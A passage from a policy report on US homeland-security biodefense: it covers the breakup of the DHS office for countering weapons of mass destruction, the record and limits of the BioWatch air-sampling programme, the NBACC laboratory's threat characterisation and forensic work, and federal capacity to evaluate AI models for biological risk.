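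The coordinator has much less power than the assistant secretary had. The assistant secretary ran an office with its own staff, contracts and budget. The coordinator has to persuade seven parts of DHS to work together, and the statement gives the post no control over their spending. FEMA's leaders, for example, can decline a request from the coordinator and assign their staff to other work.

The coordinator's post also has a weaker legal basis than the assistant secretary's, because it comes from an explanatory statement rather than an act of Congress. Departments usually follow such statements because the committees that write them also decide the next year's budget, but courts do not generally enforce them. A future secretary could leave the post empty and risk little more than complaints from Congress in letters and hearings.

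The statement also required the secretary to brief the appropriations committees within 90 days on plans to ensure "no degradation" of the office's former functions. The law took effect on 30 April, so the deadline was 29 July 2026. DHS does not seem to have announced a coordinator, and there is no public record of whether the briefing took place. DHS may still have done both, since departments often fill posts at this level without a press release and briefings to committee staff are usually private. But a group that wants to talk to DHS about AI-enabled biological risk needs to know who the coordinator is, and DHS has not made that easy to find out.

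### A plan to move everything again

On 3 April 2026, almost four weeks before the law dispersing the office took effect, the administration sent Congress its budget request for fiscal 2027. It proposed moving the office's authorities, money and staff to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal computer networks and helps the owners of power plants, dams and other infrastructure protect theirs. If Congress had agreed, some teams might have changed employers twice in about a year.

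In June the House Appropriations Committee rejected the transfer to CISA and kept the functions where the 2026 law had put them. The committee also criticized CISA for leaving some of its money unspent and for moving some money and staff to activities that Congress had not intended. It recommended about $2.35 billion for the agency, $253 million less than in 2026. CISA would have been an odd place for BioWatch, although it has experience with chemical security.

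The administration had argued for a year that the office should be dismantled, but its request would have gathered the office's authorities, money and staff in a single agency. Perhaps officials blamed the office and not the idea of keeping the work in one place. They may also just have wanted fewer units to manage, since the same request proposed merging the budgets of three headquarters organisations, including the Office of the Secretary. The committee rejected that proposal too.

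In the 2026 statement, Congress asked for a briefing on how DHS would avoid weakening the office's functions. In its 2027 report, the House committee asked the department's chief financial officer for a briefing on any additional "efficiencies gained" from the dissolution, within 120 days of the bill becoming law. The earlier question matters more for biodefense, because a department can save money by leaving specialist posts vacant and the damage may not show until an emergency.

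A committee's recommendations do not bind anyone until Congress passes a bill. If Congress passes a continuing resolution instead, it would normally carry over the ban on reorganising without permission, so the work is fairly likely to stay where it is for now. Its funding is less secure. The House committee recommended $290.3 million for the operating account that covers the biosurveillance center and the risk assessment work, $26 million less than in 2026. That account also pays for much else, so the cut may not fall on biodefense.

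### Was closing it a good idea?

The best argument for closure is that the office never made much sense as a unit, because its nuclear and biological halves shared few methods, suppliers or users. Nuclear detection depends on physics and large equipment contracts, and when a radiation monitor at a port raises an alarm, a customs officer is there to stop the truck. Biological detection depends on laboratories and local health departments, and by the time an air filter tests positive, the people who breathed the air have gone home. This mismatch seems to have strained staff too, since the office spent several years at or near the bottom of federal rankings of workplace morale.

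The office also managed equipment that other agencies used. Customs and Border Protection operates the radiation monitors at ports, so it makes sense for that agency to plan their maintenance and replacement. The Science and Technology Directorate already researched detectors and how biological agents spread, so a second research programme elsewhere in DHS risked overlapping with it.

These arguments are strong for nuclear detection but much weaker for biology. FEMA works closely with states and cities, but mostly with their emergency managers. BioWatch depends on public health laboratories and health officials, whose usual federal partner is CDC. Moving BioWatch to FEMA may bring it closer to the people who would run an evacuation or set up a shelter, but does little to connect it with those who have to decide whether a positive sample means an attack.

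FEMA has also been a poor partner to local governments lately. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the 2026 agreement, DHS held back the fiscal 2025 preparedness grants until the last week of that year, and states and cities still could not access the money almost four months later. Congress responded with new rules. One of them, according to the Congressional Research Service, stops FEMA from pausing a grant or training course in its assistance account without giving the appropriations committees ten days' notice. The Biological Support Program and the office's training work are now in that account, so the rule may give them some protection, but FEMA could still pause the work once the ten days were up.

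The claim that closure reduces duplication is only partly convincing. Under the new arrangement, Customs and Border Protection, the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service each have $1.29 million for portable detection equipment. They may run separate competitions to buy similar devices unless they are required to cooperate. Closure also did not eliminate overhead. FEMA alone received $79 million for operational support, about a fifth of all the funding transferred.

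For AI-enabled biological risk, the most serious effect of the closure is probably that no single office is now responsible. The office that wrote the 2024 report could assess a threat, change what it taught local responders and adjust its own detection programmes, all under one assistant secretary. Now the risk assessment is in the Office of the Secretary, the training and air sampling are in FEMA, and the research is in the Science and Technology Directorate. An AI company with a worrying test result now has at least three offices it could call instead of one obvious one, and each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the problem.

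*DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Science and Technology Directorate wanted more testing and evaluation sites, partnerships with industry, and new internal roles to lead its biosurveillance work. This is good news for anyone who feared that DHS was losing interest in biology. But it also means that one part of the department plans to expand its biosurveillance work while another runs the national biosurveillance center and a third pays for BioWatch. A strong coordinator could make use of this arrangement, but without one the three may build systems that do not work together.

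It is harder to judge how much expertise DHS lost. The law moved functions and money, but staff did not necessarily follow. Someone who knows how to interpret a BioWatch alarm, or which city official to call at night, can retire or work for a contractor instead of joining FEMA. FEMA was also shrinking as the new work arrived. The House Appropriations Committee wrote that FEMA's staff cuts of the past two years seemed haphazard and lacked proper analysis, and it rejected the administration's plan to cut further. It recommended $244 million more than the administration requested so that FEMA could keep enough staff.

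On balance, there was a reasonable case for breaking up the office but a poor one for how Congress did it. DHS could have given the port monitors to Customs and Border Protection and kept the biological work together, perhaps alongside the Office of Health Security. That would have answered the complaint about mixing physics with public health and left one group responsible for biological threats. Instead, Congress split the biological work among headquarters, FEMA and the research directorate during a record shutdown, and relied on a coordinator to keep the three parts working together.

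## How well can DHS detect a biological attack?

DHS watches for biological attacks mainly through BioWatch, the air-sampling programme that FEMA now pays for. A warning a day or two before the first patients fall ill could save many lives, because people exposed to anthrax, for instance, do much better if they start antibiotics before they feel ill. But DHS has not been able to show that BioWatch would give that warning, and its attempts to build a better system have failed or stalled.

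### From air filter to decision

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, and within 80 days collectors were running in 20 metropolitan areas. By 2015, more than 30 local jurisdictions were operating about 600 collectors, mostly outdoors. The steps below come from *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

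1. *Collection.* A pump draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours.
2. *Pick-up.* A worker removes the filter and takes it to a public health laboratory, which adds up to 4 hours.
3. *Laboratory test.* Technicians extract genetic material from part of the filter and run a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to measure. They run one test for each agent. If any is positive, they run several more that look for other stretches of the same agent's DNA. This takes up to 8 hours.
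4. *Decision.* If the second round is also positive, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result". A local committee of health officials and first responders then works out with DHS whether it is a threat and what to do.

The first three steps take 12 to 36 hours from the moment an agent reaches the filter. Much of that range depends on when the agent lands. A result takes about 12 hours if spores land just before the filter is collected, and 36 hours if they land on a fresh filter. The committee's discussion takes additional time.

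*Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2021) reports that BioWatch operated in 35 jurisdictions in 22 states and tested for 6 of the 14 agents that a 2017 DHS assessment had listed as airborne threats. (GAO counts five, because two of the six are close relatives.) BioWatch is also of little use against an attack that does not release a cloud of material into city air. The anthrax letters that led to its creation would probably not have set it off, since the spores spread mostly inside mailrooms and offices.

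### 149 alarms and no attacks

From 2003 to 2014, laboratories declared 149 actionable results, none from an attack or a threat to public health. All involved the tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella*. Most were for *Francisella*, and scientists attributed these to a harmless relative that lives in the environment and that people had little reason to look for before BioWatch.

CDC officials call such results false positives, but DHS does not because, as the National Academies explain, the tests did detect the DNA they were designed to find. The distinction makes no practical difference to a health commissioner who has to decide whether to open antibiotic clinics.

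The problem did get smaller. DHS dropped the *Brucella* test in 2008, tightened the cut-off for a positive result in 2011, and by the end of 2012 had adopted tests that separate the dangerous kinds of *Francisella* from the harmless ones. There were no more actionable results through 2014. GAO thought this was consistent with the tests having improved but did not check whether the changes were the cause. A stricter cut-off also makes a test more likely to miss a faint trace of a dangerous pathogen. The National Academies warned that no fix would be permanent, since new strains and new relatives keep evolving.

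The number of attacks BioWatch would miss is much harder to measure. Nobody can release a live agent over a city to test the collectors, so DHS relied on chamber tests, harmless stand-ins and computer models. Officials told GAO that the system could detect a catastrophic attack, meaning one that caused 10,000 casualties. But they had never specified how sensitive the equipment must be to do that, and none of the modelling studies used the test results to check the claim. GAO therefore concluded only that DHS did not know whether BioWatch would work, not that it would fail. It recommended that DHS not upgrade the system until DHS knew, and later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

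The inspector general found that collectors in 34 of the 35 jurisdictions sometimes failed to take their daily samples in 2018 and 2019. Loss of power caused 906 failures, including some where people unplugged the machines, and vandalism, tampering or theft caused 13. About 600 collectors working every day over the period audited should produce some 387,000 samples, so if each failure lost one day's sample, BioWatch missed only about 1 in 400. The finding that 28 states had no collectors is also a little unfair, because the programme covers some of the largest metropolitan areas and so reaches far more people than a count of states suggests.

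The gap in the list of agents is more serious. The inspector general reasonably wanted DHS to update the list using the latest threat assessment, but GAO was right that DHS should first establish how sensitive the system is. Until then, nobody can tell how much protection adding agents or cities would provide.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that BioWatch produces 12 false detections a year, that an attack it could detect happens once in 50 years, and that it catches 80% of such attacks. The first number is close to the average for 2003 to 2014. The other two are invented because nobody knows the true values.

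- True alarms per year: 1/50 × 0.8 = 0.016
- False alarms per year: 12
- Chance that a given alarm is an attack: 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 12) = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

That is roughly 1 in 750. Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Careless laboratory work is not the reason, since with 600 filters a day, 12 false detections a year is only about 1 for every 18,000 filters. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

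| Assumption | Chance that an alarm is an attack |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.13% |
| BioWatch catches every attack | 0.17% |
| Attacks are ten times as common | 1.3% |
| One false detection a year | 1.6% |
| One false detection a year and attacks ten times as common | 14% |

More sensitive equipment would catch more attacks but barely change the chance that a given alarm is real. Cutting false detections would raise that chance a great deal. It would also rise if AI made attacks more common, but with 12 false alarms a year, an official would still be right to doubt any single alarm.

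The calculation considers each alarm in isolation, but in practice officials have a lot of other information to help them judge it. A large release would probably show up on several collectors at once, and a positive test for an agent that had never triggered an alarm would be much more worrying than another positive for *Francisella*. Officials may also have intelligence about a plot.

The sensible response to a lone alarm is to start with steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse. Officials can retest what is left of the filter, check neighbouring collectors and ask hospitals about unusual cases before they hand out antibiotics or close a transit system. They can't ignore the alarm, because a 1 in 750 chance of an attack with 10,000 casualties works out at about 13 expected casualties. That easily justifies a night's work in a laboratory, but not the evacuation of a city. However,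 each check uses up some of the warning time that BioWatch is supposed to provide.

Repeated false alarms also make people less willing to act. Timothy Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, said that health authorities needed assurance that BioWatch was "not crying wolf", and that DHS could not credibly offer it (WUSF, 2015). A department spokesman replied that BioWatch was the only system of its kind in the country and a critical part of its defences, which could be true even if Persons was right.

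Responding to an alarm takes judgement, so officials need practice. From 2015 to 2018, BioWatch staff ran full-scale exercises with local officials and found that some laboratories had no backup staff, important people were left out of the decision, and some officials were unsure how to warn the public. After BioWatch moved into the CWMD Office in 2018, its leaders left such exercises to the jurisdictions. The inspector general objected, and the office promised a five-year exercise schedule.

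### Three attempts at something better

DHS began work in 2003 on Gen-3, an automated collector that would have done its own laboratory test every four to six hours and sent the result electronically. Five companies bid, two won contracts, and only one got through all the tests. GAO found in 2012 that DHS had approved the purchase without properly comparing the alternatives or weighing costs against benefits. DHS then commissioned a comparison, decided that the benefits did not justify the cost, and cancelled Gen-3 in April 2014. In September 2018, it also cancelled a more modest plan to improve the existing collectors.

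The third attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BioDetection 21), began in 2019. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes a system in which a sensor monitors the air continuously and an algorithm trained to recognize normal air flags anything unusual. A collector then takes a sample, which responders screen on the spot before a laboratory confirms the result. If the system worked, it would eliminate most of the day that BioWatch spends collecting air samples on its filters.

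But pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce the same kind of signal as a dangerous agent. DHS hoped the algorithm would tell them apart, though nobody had built one for this purpose in a civilian city. Continuous monitoring also makes the base-rate problem worse at the first step. If 600 sensors each gave one reading a minute, they would produce about 315 million readings a year, and an error rate of one in a million would still cause a false alarm almost every day. The later steps are meant to filter out these false alarms, but people have to do that work each time.

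Defense Daily reported that leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties worried that the CWMD Office was "cutting procedural corners" and that the equipment might miss certain dangerous agents. The department's under secretary for management put the BioWatch replacement programme on hold pending an assessment of what was needed (*DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*). Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends* reports that a bipartisan commission called BioWatch a failure and its successors failed or failing. GAO found that, as of March 2024, DHS had still not shown that it was checking whether the technology was ready before making key decisions.

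Budget records in OpenOMB's *Research and Development* show that DHS also intended to transfer a small amount of biodetection development money, about $2.1 million from fiscal 2025, to the Coast Guard. Meanwhile, the older BioWatch system continues, and a DHS funding notice, *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, invited applications for another round.

### Putting other agencies' data together

Staff at the National Biosurveillance Integration Center search other agencies' data on human, animal and plant disease and the environment for patterns that no single agency would notice. For example, an analyst might connect a few sick cattle in one county with unusual pneumonia cases in the next, even if neither seemed important to the department that recorded it. The center does not run air samplers.

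This arrangement is weak because the center depends on data from agencies that have their own analysts and priorities. If they send it late, or send only what they have already published, the center can add little. GAO told Congress in February 2022 that the options for dealing with the center's problems ranged from strengthening its ability to do its present job to repealing the law that created it, an option auditors rarely list. Two years later, GAO still named the center among DHS's biosurveillance challenges.

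There is a decent case for keeping the center. An engineered agent might first appear as scattered cases of unexplained illness rather than as a match on a list of known agents, and combining data is how one would notice the pattern. AI may make this work easier, but it doesn't give the center any right to the data.

### The plans of 2026

Biosurveillance is now one of the top three priorities of the Science and Technology Directorate. Wilkinson reported that in September 2026 its deputy under secretary, Julie Brewer, promised "large investments" in combining data and in detectors for high-threat places. Several of the newer plans are still only intentions. The directorate has long tested equipment in New York, and Brewer said boxes in the subway there typically hold about 16 detection technologies under trial.

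| Plan | Stage reached by November 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for detection algorithms | Under way, with eight finalists | Up to $999,990 |
| Request for information on AI and anomaly detection | DHS published it in May | None; it only asks for ideas |
| More test sites | Under consideration, with Austin, Miami and Seattle as candidates | No sum given |
| New posts in the directorate's advanced research agency | DHS says it will hire | No sum given |
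| "Large investments" | Promised | No sum given |

The most concrete item is the prize for algorithms that find known, novel and unknown threats in *metagenomic* data, the mix of genetic sequences from everything in an environmental sample. The eight finalists, including teams from Rice University, UCLA and the company Valthos, each receive up to $10,000. Up to three will advance to the last stage and receive up to $75,000 each, and the winner can receive up to $450,000, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026).

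The prize is a cheap way to attract people who would never bid for a government contract. But the whole prize fund is a little over 1% of what Congress gave FEMA in 2026 for the programme that includes BioWatch. The winner will have written only an algorithm, so someone would still have to pay for samplers, sequencing machines and laboratory staff. DHS calls the prize the opening effort in a campaign to build a new generation of biosurveillance. It once made a similar claim about BioDetection 21, which it described as the replacement for BioWatch.

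### Could anyone detect an engineered agent?

BioWatch tests for particular stretches of DNA from a short list of agents, so its chances of detecting an engineered agent depend on how much the attacker changed. If someone only made a listed bacterium resistant to an antibiotic, the tests would probably still detect it, though they might not reveal the resistance. They would miss a new agent, or one without the stretches of DNA they look for. GAO pointed out in 2021 that finding a modified agent requires tests for structures that may be "unknown to anyone but the attacker". In announcing the finalists, DHS acknowledged that traditional detection methods are not sufficient when people can engineer threats by computer.

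This may matter less in the near future than it seems. The evidence so far suggests that AI does more to help people with known agents than to produce working new ones, and in 2021 BioWatch could detect fewer than half of the known agents on the department's list.

Sequencing depends less on a list of known agents. A laboratory reads much of the genetic material in a sample, and software searches it for anything suspicious, such as a sequence that resembles a dangerous family of viruses, a fragment that is becoming more common every week, or a join between pieces of DNA that do not occur together in nature. The software still compares what it finds with what scientists already know. False alarms are a harder problem than with tests for specific agents, because air and sewage are full of microbes that nobody has described. A laboratory can confirm a suspected case of plague with a second test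 for plague, but no ready-made second test exists for something entirely new.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, CDC began to monitor sewage across the country and to test samples from arriving travellers who volunteered and from aircraft wastewater. Sewage monitoring covers whole communities, including people who never see a doctor, but it can detect an agent only after people are infected, and only if they shed it in a form that survives in the sewers. Travellers' samples can give early warning of a disease spreading abroad and show roughly where it came from, but they come from small numbers of people at a few airports and would do little to reveal a release in a US city such as Denver.

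Both are best suited to a contagious agent that spreads for weeks before anyone understands what is happening. Such an agent is arguably the worst case for AI-enabled biological risk, and BioWatch offers the least against it. Air sampling is better suited to an agent like anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person and does most of its harm through a single release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, who treat COVID-19 as a stress test that the existing systems failed, want monitoring that runs continuously instead of starting up in an emergency. DHS and CDC would have to share that work, since mostly health officials would act on a sewage result.

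These methods work only after a release. DHS has an earlier chance to detect dangerous material at the border, but *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) points out that agents who seize suspicious biological material have no standard procedure for identifying it. Writing one would cost far less than a new network of sensors.

### How much should anyone worry about BioWatch?

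Experts told The New York Times that US detection technology was inefficient and outdated. The newspaper's article, "25 Years After the Anthrax Attacks, America Remains Vulnerable" (11 November 2026), also said that attempts to modernise the technology had ended for lack of funding, while promising private technology went unused.

Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon analyst who writes about weapons of mass destruction, thought it was ridiculous to judge the whole country's preparedness through a "soda straw focus" on air samplers, because preparedness also includes prevention, protection, response and recovery. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, does not claim that BioWatch is good. He writes that the national laboratories threw it together in a hurry, and that it survived partly because nobody wanted the blame for closing a flawed system that might one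 day have caught an attack.

Doctors found the 2001 anthrax attacks when people fell ill, and hospitals and laboratories would probably be the first to notice many future attacks. Even a perfect detector would not help people in a city with no antibiotics to hand out. In *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, Mauroni (2026) recalls the Army sending detection vehicles to the Pentagon after the anthrax letters, a step that would not have prevented anyone's exposure.

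Good hospitals are less able to make up for poor detection when an engineered agent spreads slowly, because doctors tend to notice a disease late if its early symptoms look like flu. A country could still lose the weeks when a response would matter most.

Mauroni and the Times also disagree about why the upgrades failed. Mauroni blames Congress for holding DHS back and DHS for failing to make its case. GAO's audits suggest that the first two upgrades, at least, did not fail for lack of money. DHS cancelled them after its own studies found that the benefits did not justify the cost. Mauroni also recalls that Northrop Grumman once offered an improved but more expensive BioWatch, and that DHS lacked the ability to test and evaluate what industry was proposing. If he is right, the new test sites may matter more than the prize, because DHS will soon have to judge whether algorithms can recognise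 threats nobody has seen before.

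## What does the DHS biodefense laboratory do, and how secure is its future?

After an alarm, or once people fall ill, officials still have to find out how dangerous the agent is and who released it. DHS has its own laboratory for this work, NBACC, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It was the first national laboratory the department created and had more than 150 staff by 2020, according to DHS's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*.

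One half of NBACC does *threat characterisation*, running experiments on dangerous agents to learn what they can do. The other half, the National Bioforensic Analysis Center, examines evidence. Both rely on high containment. NBACC has laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, where staff in suits with their own air supply can handle agents such as Ebola virus.

DHS owns the laboratory and funds it through its Science and Technology Directorate, and a contractor runs it. A subsidiary of Battelle, a large nonprofit research company, won the first contract in 2006. Battelle later won a renewal worth up to $480.6 million over up to ten years, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million To Manage Biodefense Center*.

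NBACC is a federally funded research and development center. Contracting rules let such centers see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors would not, and forbid them to use it to compete with private firms. An AI company might therefore show NBACC an unreleased model's output with less fear of helping a rival.

### Measuring a threat

To estimate how bad an attack would be, planners need figures they often can't look up, such as how much of an agent a person must breathe in to fall ill and how long the agent survives in air. In 2020, NBACC scientists measured how quickly the virus that causes COVID-19 dies in air. Simulated summer sunlight destroyed most of it within minutes, but in the dark it lasted for hours.

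Such figures can change an estimate enormously. Suppose that an agent takes 30 minutes to drift across a district (the numbers here are invented):

- If half of it dies every 5 minutes, the share still alive at the far side is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.
- If half of it dies every 50 minutes, the share is 0.5^0.6, or about 66%.

The second figure is about 42 times the first. A planner who doesn't know which is right has little basis for deciding how many courses of a drug to buy.

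### Tracing the source

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, showed how little capacity the government had for biological forensics. Mauroni recalls that many people at first suspected al-Qaeda because it had attacked the country only a month earlier. The powder provided some clues, since the spores in the first batch of letters were brownish and clumped, while those sent to the Senate were more refined and floated freely.

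Years of genetic work led the FBI to a flask of spores at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. The FBI concluded that a scientist there, Bruce Ivins, had sent the anthrax letters, but he died in 2008 before any trial. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove this on its own. As in this case, genetic sequencing can narrow the search to a few laboratories, but investigators need other evidence to identify the person responsible.

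The center's work was in the news again in 2026. On 31 January, officials searched a Las Vegas house after what began as a code-violation call, and investigators sent more than 1,000 samples for testing, according to ABC News' *1,000 samples sent for testing after possible biological lab found* (2026). *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides from SNCTC, the police-led counter-terrorism center in southern Nevada, links the case to an illegal laboratory that a code enforcement officer found in Reedley, California, in 2022.

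Howell (2026) reports in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* that the samples went to the National Bioforensic Analysis Center. Local television reported that they went to an FBI laboratory in Maryland, which is probably the same place, since the FBI uses the center for its biological cases.

KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reported that most of the items were parts for medical test kits. Others were ingredients of flu vaccines and some older influenza samples, and full genetic sequencing confirmed that these were not new or engineered variants. But many of the materials had decayed in poor storage, and the FBI could not definitively determine which agents had been present. The tests also did not show why the materials had been kept in a garage.

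Howell suggests that the two laboratories could have been testbeds for AI-enabled weapons, but says their owner may simply be an opportunistic criminal. The FBI's findings in Las Vegas fit the second explanation better.

The case is encouraging in one respect, because after an AI-enabled attack, investigators would ask early on whether someone had engineered the sample. But influenza is relatively easy to check, because scientists have sequenced so many flu viruses that an unusual one stands out. They would have much less to compare with an agent that an AI model had designed from scratch. The FBI also announced its results more than a month after the search, which was fine for a garage full of old test kits but would be slow during an outbreak.

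### What NBACC could add on AI

The laboratory would not need a new mandate to work on AI-enabled biological threats. *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (Shea, 2006) describes the laboratory's mission as covering "current and future biological threats", their likely consequences and the country's vulnerabilities to them.

NBACC's most distinctive contribution would be to check whether a model's alarming output is true. Other agencies and AI companies can test what a model will say, but few of them can test a prediction about a dangerous agent in a laboratory. If a biological AI model predicted that a change to a viral protein would defeat an antibody drug in the national stockpile, NBACC could make the altered protein without any live virus and see whether the drug still binds to it. HHS would learn that it may need another drug if the prediction is right, and the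 developer would have one less reason to restrict the model if it is wrong.

Predictions about a whole pathogen are much harder to test. The only conclusive test of whether a model can design a more dangerous virus is to build the virus, and a successful test would leave the laboratory with a new pathogen and proof that the model works. NBACC would do better to accept weaker evidence. It could test isolated parts, or count how many of a model's designs work in harmless viruses, as the Stanford team did with bacteriophages. Neither would be conclusive, but both could show whether a model's abilities were improving.

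NBACC is also limited by speed, because a high-containment experiment can take months, while a model can produce thousands of predictions in an afternoon. The lab could test only a handful of them, so someone would have to choose well which ones to test.

NBACC could also improve other people's risk assessments. Cleared NBACC staff could review a set of model answers and tell an AI company which ones matter. The company could then adjust its filters without learning the reasons or seeing the classified evidence on why real weapons programmes failed. DHS would still have to be careful, because a list of what the government worries about most is itself sensitive.

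AI could make biological attacks easier or harder to attribute. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution as a form of deterrence, since people who expect to be caught may not attack. That should work on a government that fears retaliation, but not on someone who expects to die, and it does not prevent accidents. Software trained on published designs can already guess which laboratory built a piece of DNA, because biologists have habits in how they put DNA together. Howell warns that AI could make agents harder to attribute. This might happen if many laboratories come to use the same design model, so that their DNA shows the model's patterns instead of their own.

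AI companies' records could make up for some of this. If NBACC recovered an unusual sequence, the FBI could ask a company, with a court order if necessary, whether any customer had requested something similar. But the developer of a downloaded model would have no such records.

### Does studying threats create them?

People have objected to NBACC's threat characterisation work since before its building existed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States has ratified, bans developing or holding biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. In a 2004 briefing, an official listed NBACC tasks that included acquiring, growing, modifying, packaging and dispersing agents. The arms-control specialists Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel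 argued that some of this work would amount to developing weapons. Leonard had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty.

DHS replied that the work was defensive and that the treaty allows defensive work. It also has an internal process for reviewing projects against the treaty. The defensive argument is sound but incomplete. A country can't choose drugs, masks or disinfectants sensibly without knowing how agents behave, and the experiments need only small amounts. But whether the treaty allows a project depends largely on its purpose, which outsiders can't see. If Russia announced a programme with the same list of tasks, American officials would probably not accept an internal Russian review as proof that it was harmless. A rival government that suspects NBACC of offensive work might expand its own programme in response.

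Secrecy makes this worse because it hides poor or needless experiments and leaves other governments guessing about the lab's work. NBACC's defenders reasonably say that publishing a study of the country's weak points would help attackers, but not everything has to be secret. NBACC published its COVID-19 results in scientific journals, for example.

The safety objection is that every additional high-containment laboratory creates more chances for an accident and trains more people to handle dangerous agents. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the worst biological attack in recent American history came from inside the biodefense programme, and air filters and protective suits would not have stopped it. Two laboratories near NBACC have also had to stop work. One was the Army's laboratory, where CDC halted research on the most dangerous agents in 2019, partly because of problems with how the laboratory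 decontaminated wastewater.

The other neighbour is the Integrated Research Facility, which belongs to NIH, not DHS. NIH halted work there in April 2025 after a safety incident in March. The facility had 168 staff, and in 2026 Maryland lawmakers were still asking when it would be fully operational, according to the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks, McClain Delaney Press Trump Administration on Changes*.

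These objections are much weaker against forensics, which deals with agents that somebody else has already made or collected, and weaker against measuring how a known agent behaves. They are strongest against making new agents to see what an attacker might do. AI would tend to push the laboratory toward this work, since models can keep suggesting things to try. Before NBACC took on such work, DHS would be wise to have outside experts with security clearances review each project, and to say publicly which kinds of experiment it will not do.

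### Who pays for it, and who defends it

President Trump's budget proposal for fiscal 2018 would have eliminated the laboratory's funding. Lawmakers, notably Maryland's members of Congress, fought to preserve the laboratory, Capital News Service reported. Congress continued to fund it, and two years later it was studying COVID-19.

DHS pays for NBACC, but much of the benefit goes to the FBI and the intelligence agencies, so a DHS budget official looking for savings can cut it without doing much harm to the department's own programmes. But NBACC also provides skilled jobs in one state, in a building that the Congressional Research Service expected to cost $128 million, and senators will fight to keep it. The CWMD Office's work was spread around the country, and it had no such local defenders when Congress dismantled it.

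NBACC already belonged to the Science and Technology Directorate, so the 2026 law that dispersed the CWMD Office did not have to move it. The table shows the directorate's budget in millions of dollars, using figures from the House Appropriations Committee. The first line normally covers NBACC's running costs.

| Directorate account | Fiscal 2026 law | Fiscal 2027 request | House committee, fiscal 2027 |
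|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and support | 352.8 | 372.3 | 384.0 |
| Procurement, construction and improvements | 51.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Research and development | 426.9 | 341.4 | 431.4 |
| **Total** | **831.2** | **753.7** | **855.4** |

The administration asked for 9% less for the directorate overall, but the proposed cut fell mostly on research. It requested more for operations than Congress had provided in 2026, and the House committee added to that. This is mildly good news for NBACC, although the totals don't show its share and the committee didn't mention NBACC when discussing the directorate. For scale, the Battelle renewal averaged at most $48 million a year, about 6% of the directorate's 2026 budget.

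Of the $40 million for construction and improvements, $25 million is for closing the department's old animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York. That leaves $15 million for critical improvements to all the directorate's laboratories. The committee also told DHS to check, before starting or continuing any research, whether another department such as the Pentagon already funds similar work. NBACC's threat characterisation is an obvious candidate for that check because there is an Army biodefense laboratory on the same base, though its forensic work would be harder to replace.

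Closure therefore looks unlikely in the near future. A slow decline is more plausible, in which the laboratory stays open but puts off repairs and loses specialists. DHS must notify the appropriations committees 30 days before it cuts a programme by 10% or more, so several smaller cuts would attract less attention. The operating contract is also uncertain, because DHS awarded the renewal in the mid-2010s and a full ten-year term would be at or near its end. Anyone planning a multi-year project with NBACC may want to ask DHS first who will be running the laboratory over that period.

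## Do DHS and HHS have staff who can judge AI models?

DHS and HHS employ many people who understand dangerous pathogens but few who are known to test AI models, and hardly anyone who does both. In 2024 DHS ran a well-publicized drive to hire AI experts, then gave them work other than testing models. A small center in the Commerce Department does most federal testing of AI models. It has good access to AI companies but little money.

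### What a test takes

To find out whether a new AI model would help someone rebuild a dangerous virus, officials need the model itself, preferably before its release and with its safeguards off, because refusals hide what it can do. Machine learning engineers then have to get the model to perform at its best, because a dangerous model can look harmless if they test it badly. This takes the right software tools, clear instructions for the model and plenty of computing power.

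Biologists have to write the test questions and mark the models' answers. Some of them need security clearances to read the classified evidence on real weapons programmes. Biologists and engineers also need to work together, because an engineer can't tell whether a confidently worded laboratory protocol is nonsense, and a virologist may not notice that a model stopped halfway through a task because someone set its computing limit too low.

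All of this measures only what the model can do. Measuring uplift also requires a trial with human participants, and even Active Site's trial was too small to be conclusive.

### The DHS AI Corps

In February 2024 DHS announced that it would hire 50 AI experts for a new AI Corps. FedScoop reported that DHS modelled the corps on the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, and put it in the office of the chief information officer. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS launches hiring push for new AI Corps* (2024), the jobs were remote, at grade GS-15 (the top of the ordinary federal pay scale), and open to applicants without government experience.

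DHS used flexible hiring rules that the government had recently introduced for AI jobs, including direct-hire authority. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, can grant this authority when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. According to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, the hiring agency must still advertise the job but can then appoint any qualified applicant, without the usual ranking of candidates or preference for veterans.

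DHS had over 3,000 applications for the jobs by April, according to Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024), and more than 6,000 expressions of interest by June, Federal News Network reported. But in late June it announced only its first 10 hires, so even with the faster rules it took more than four months to fill a fifth of the places.

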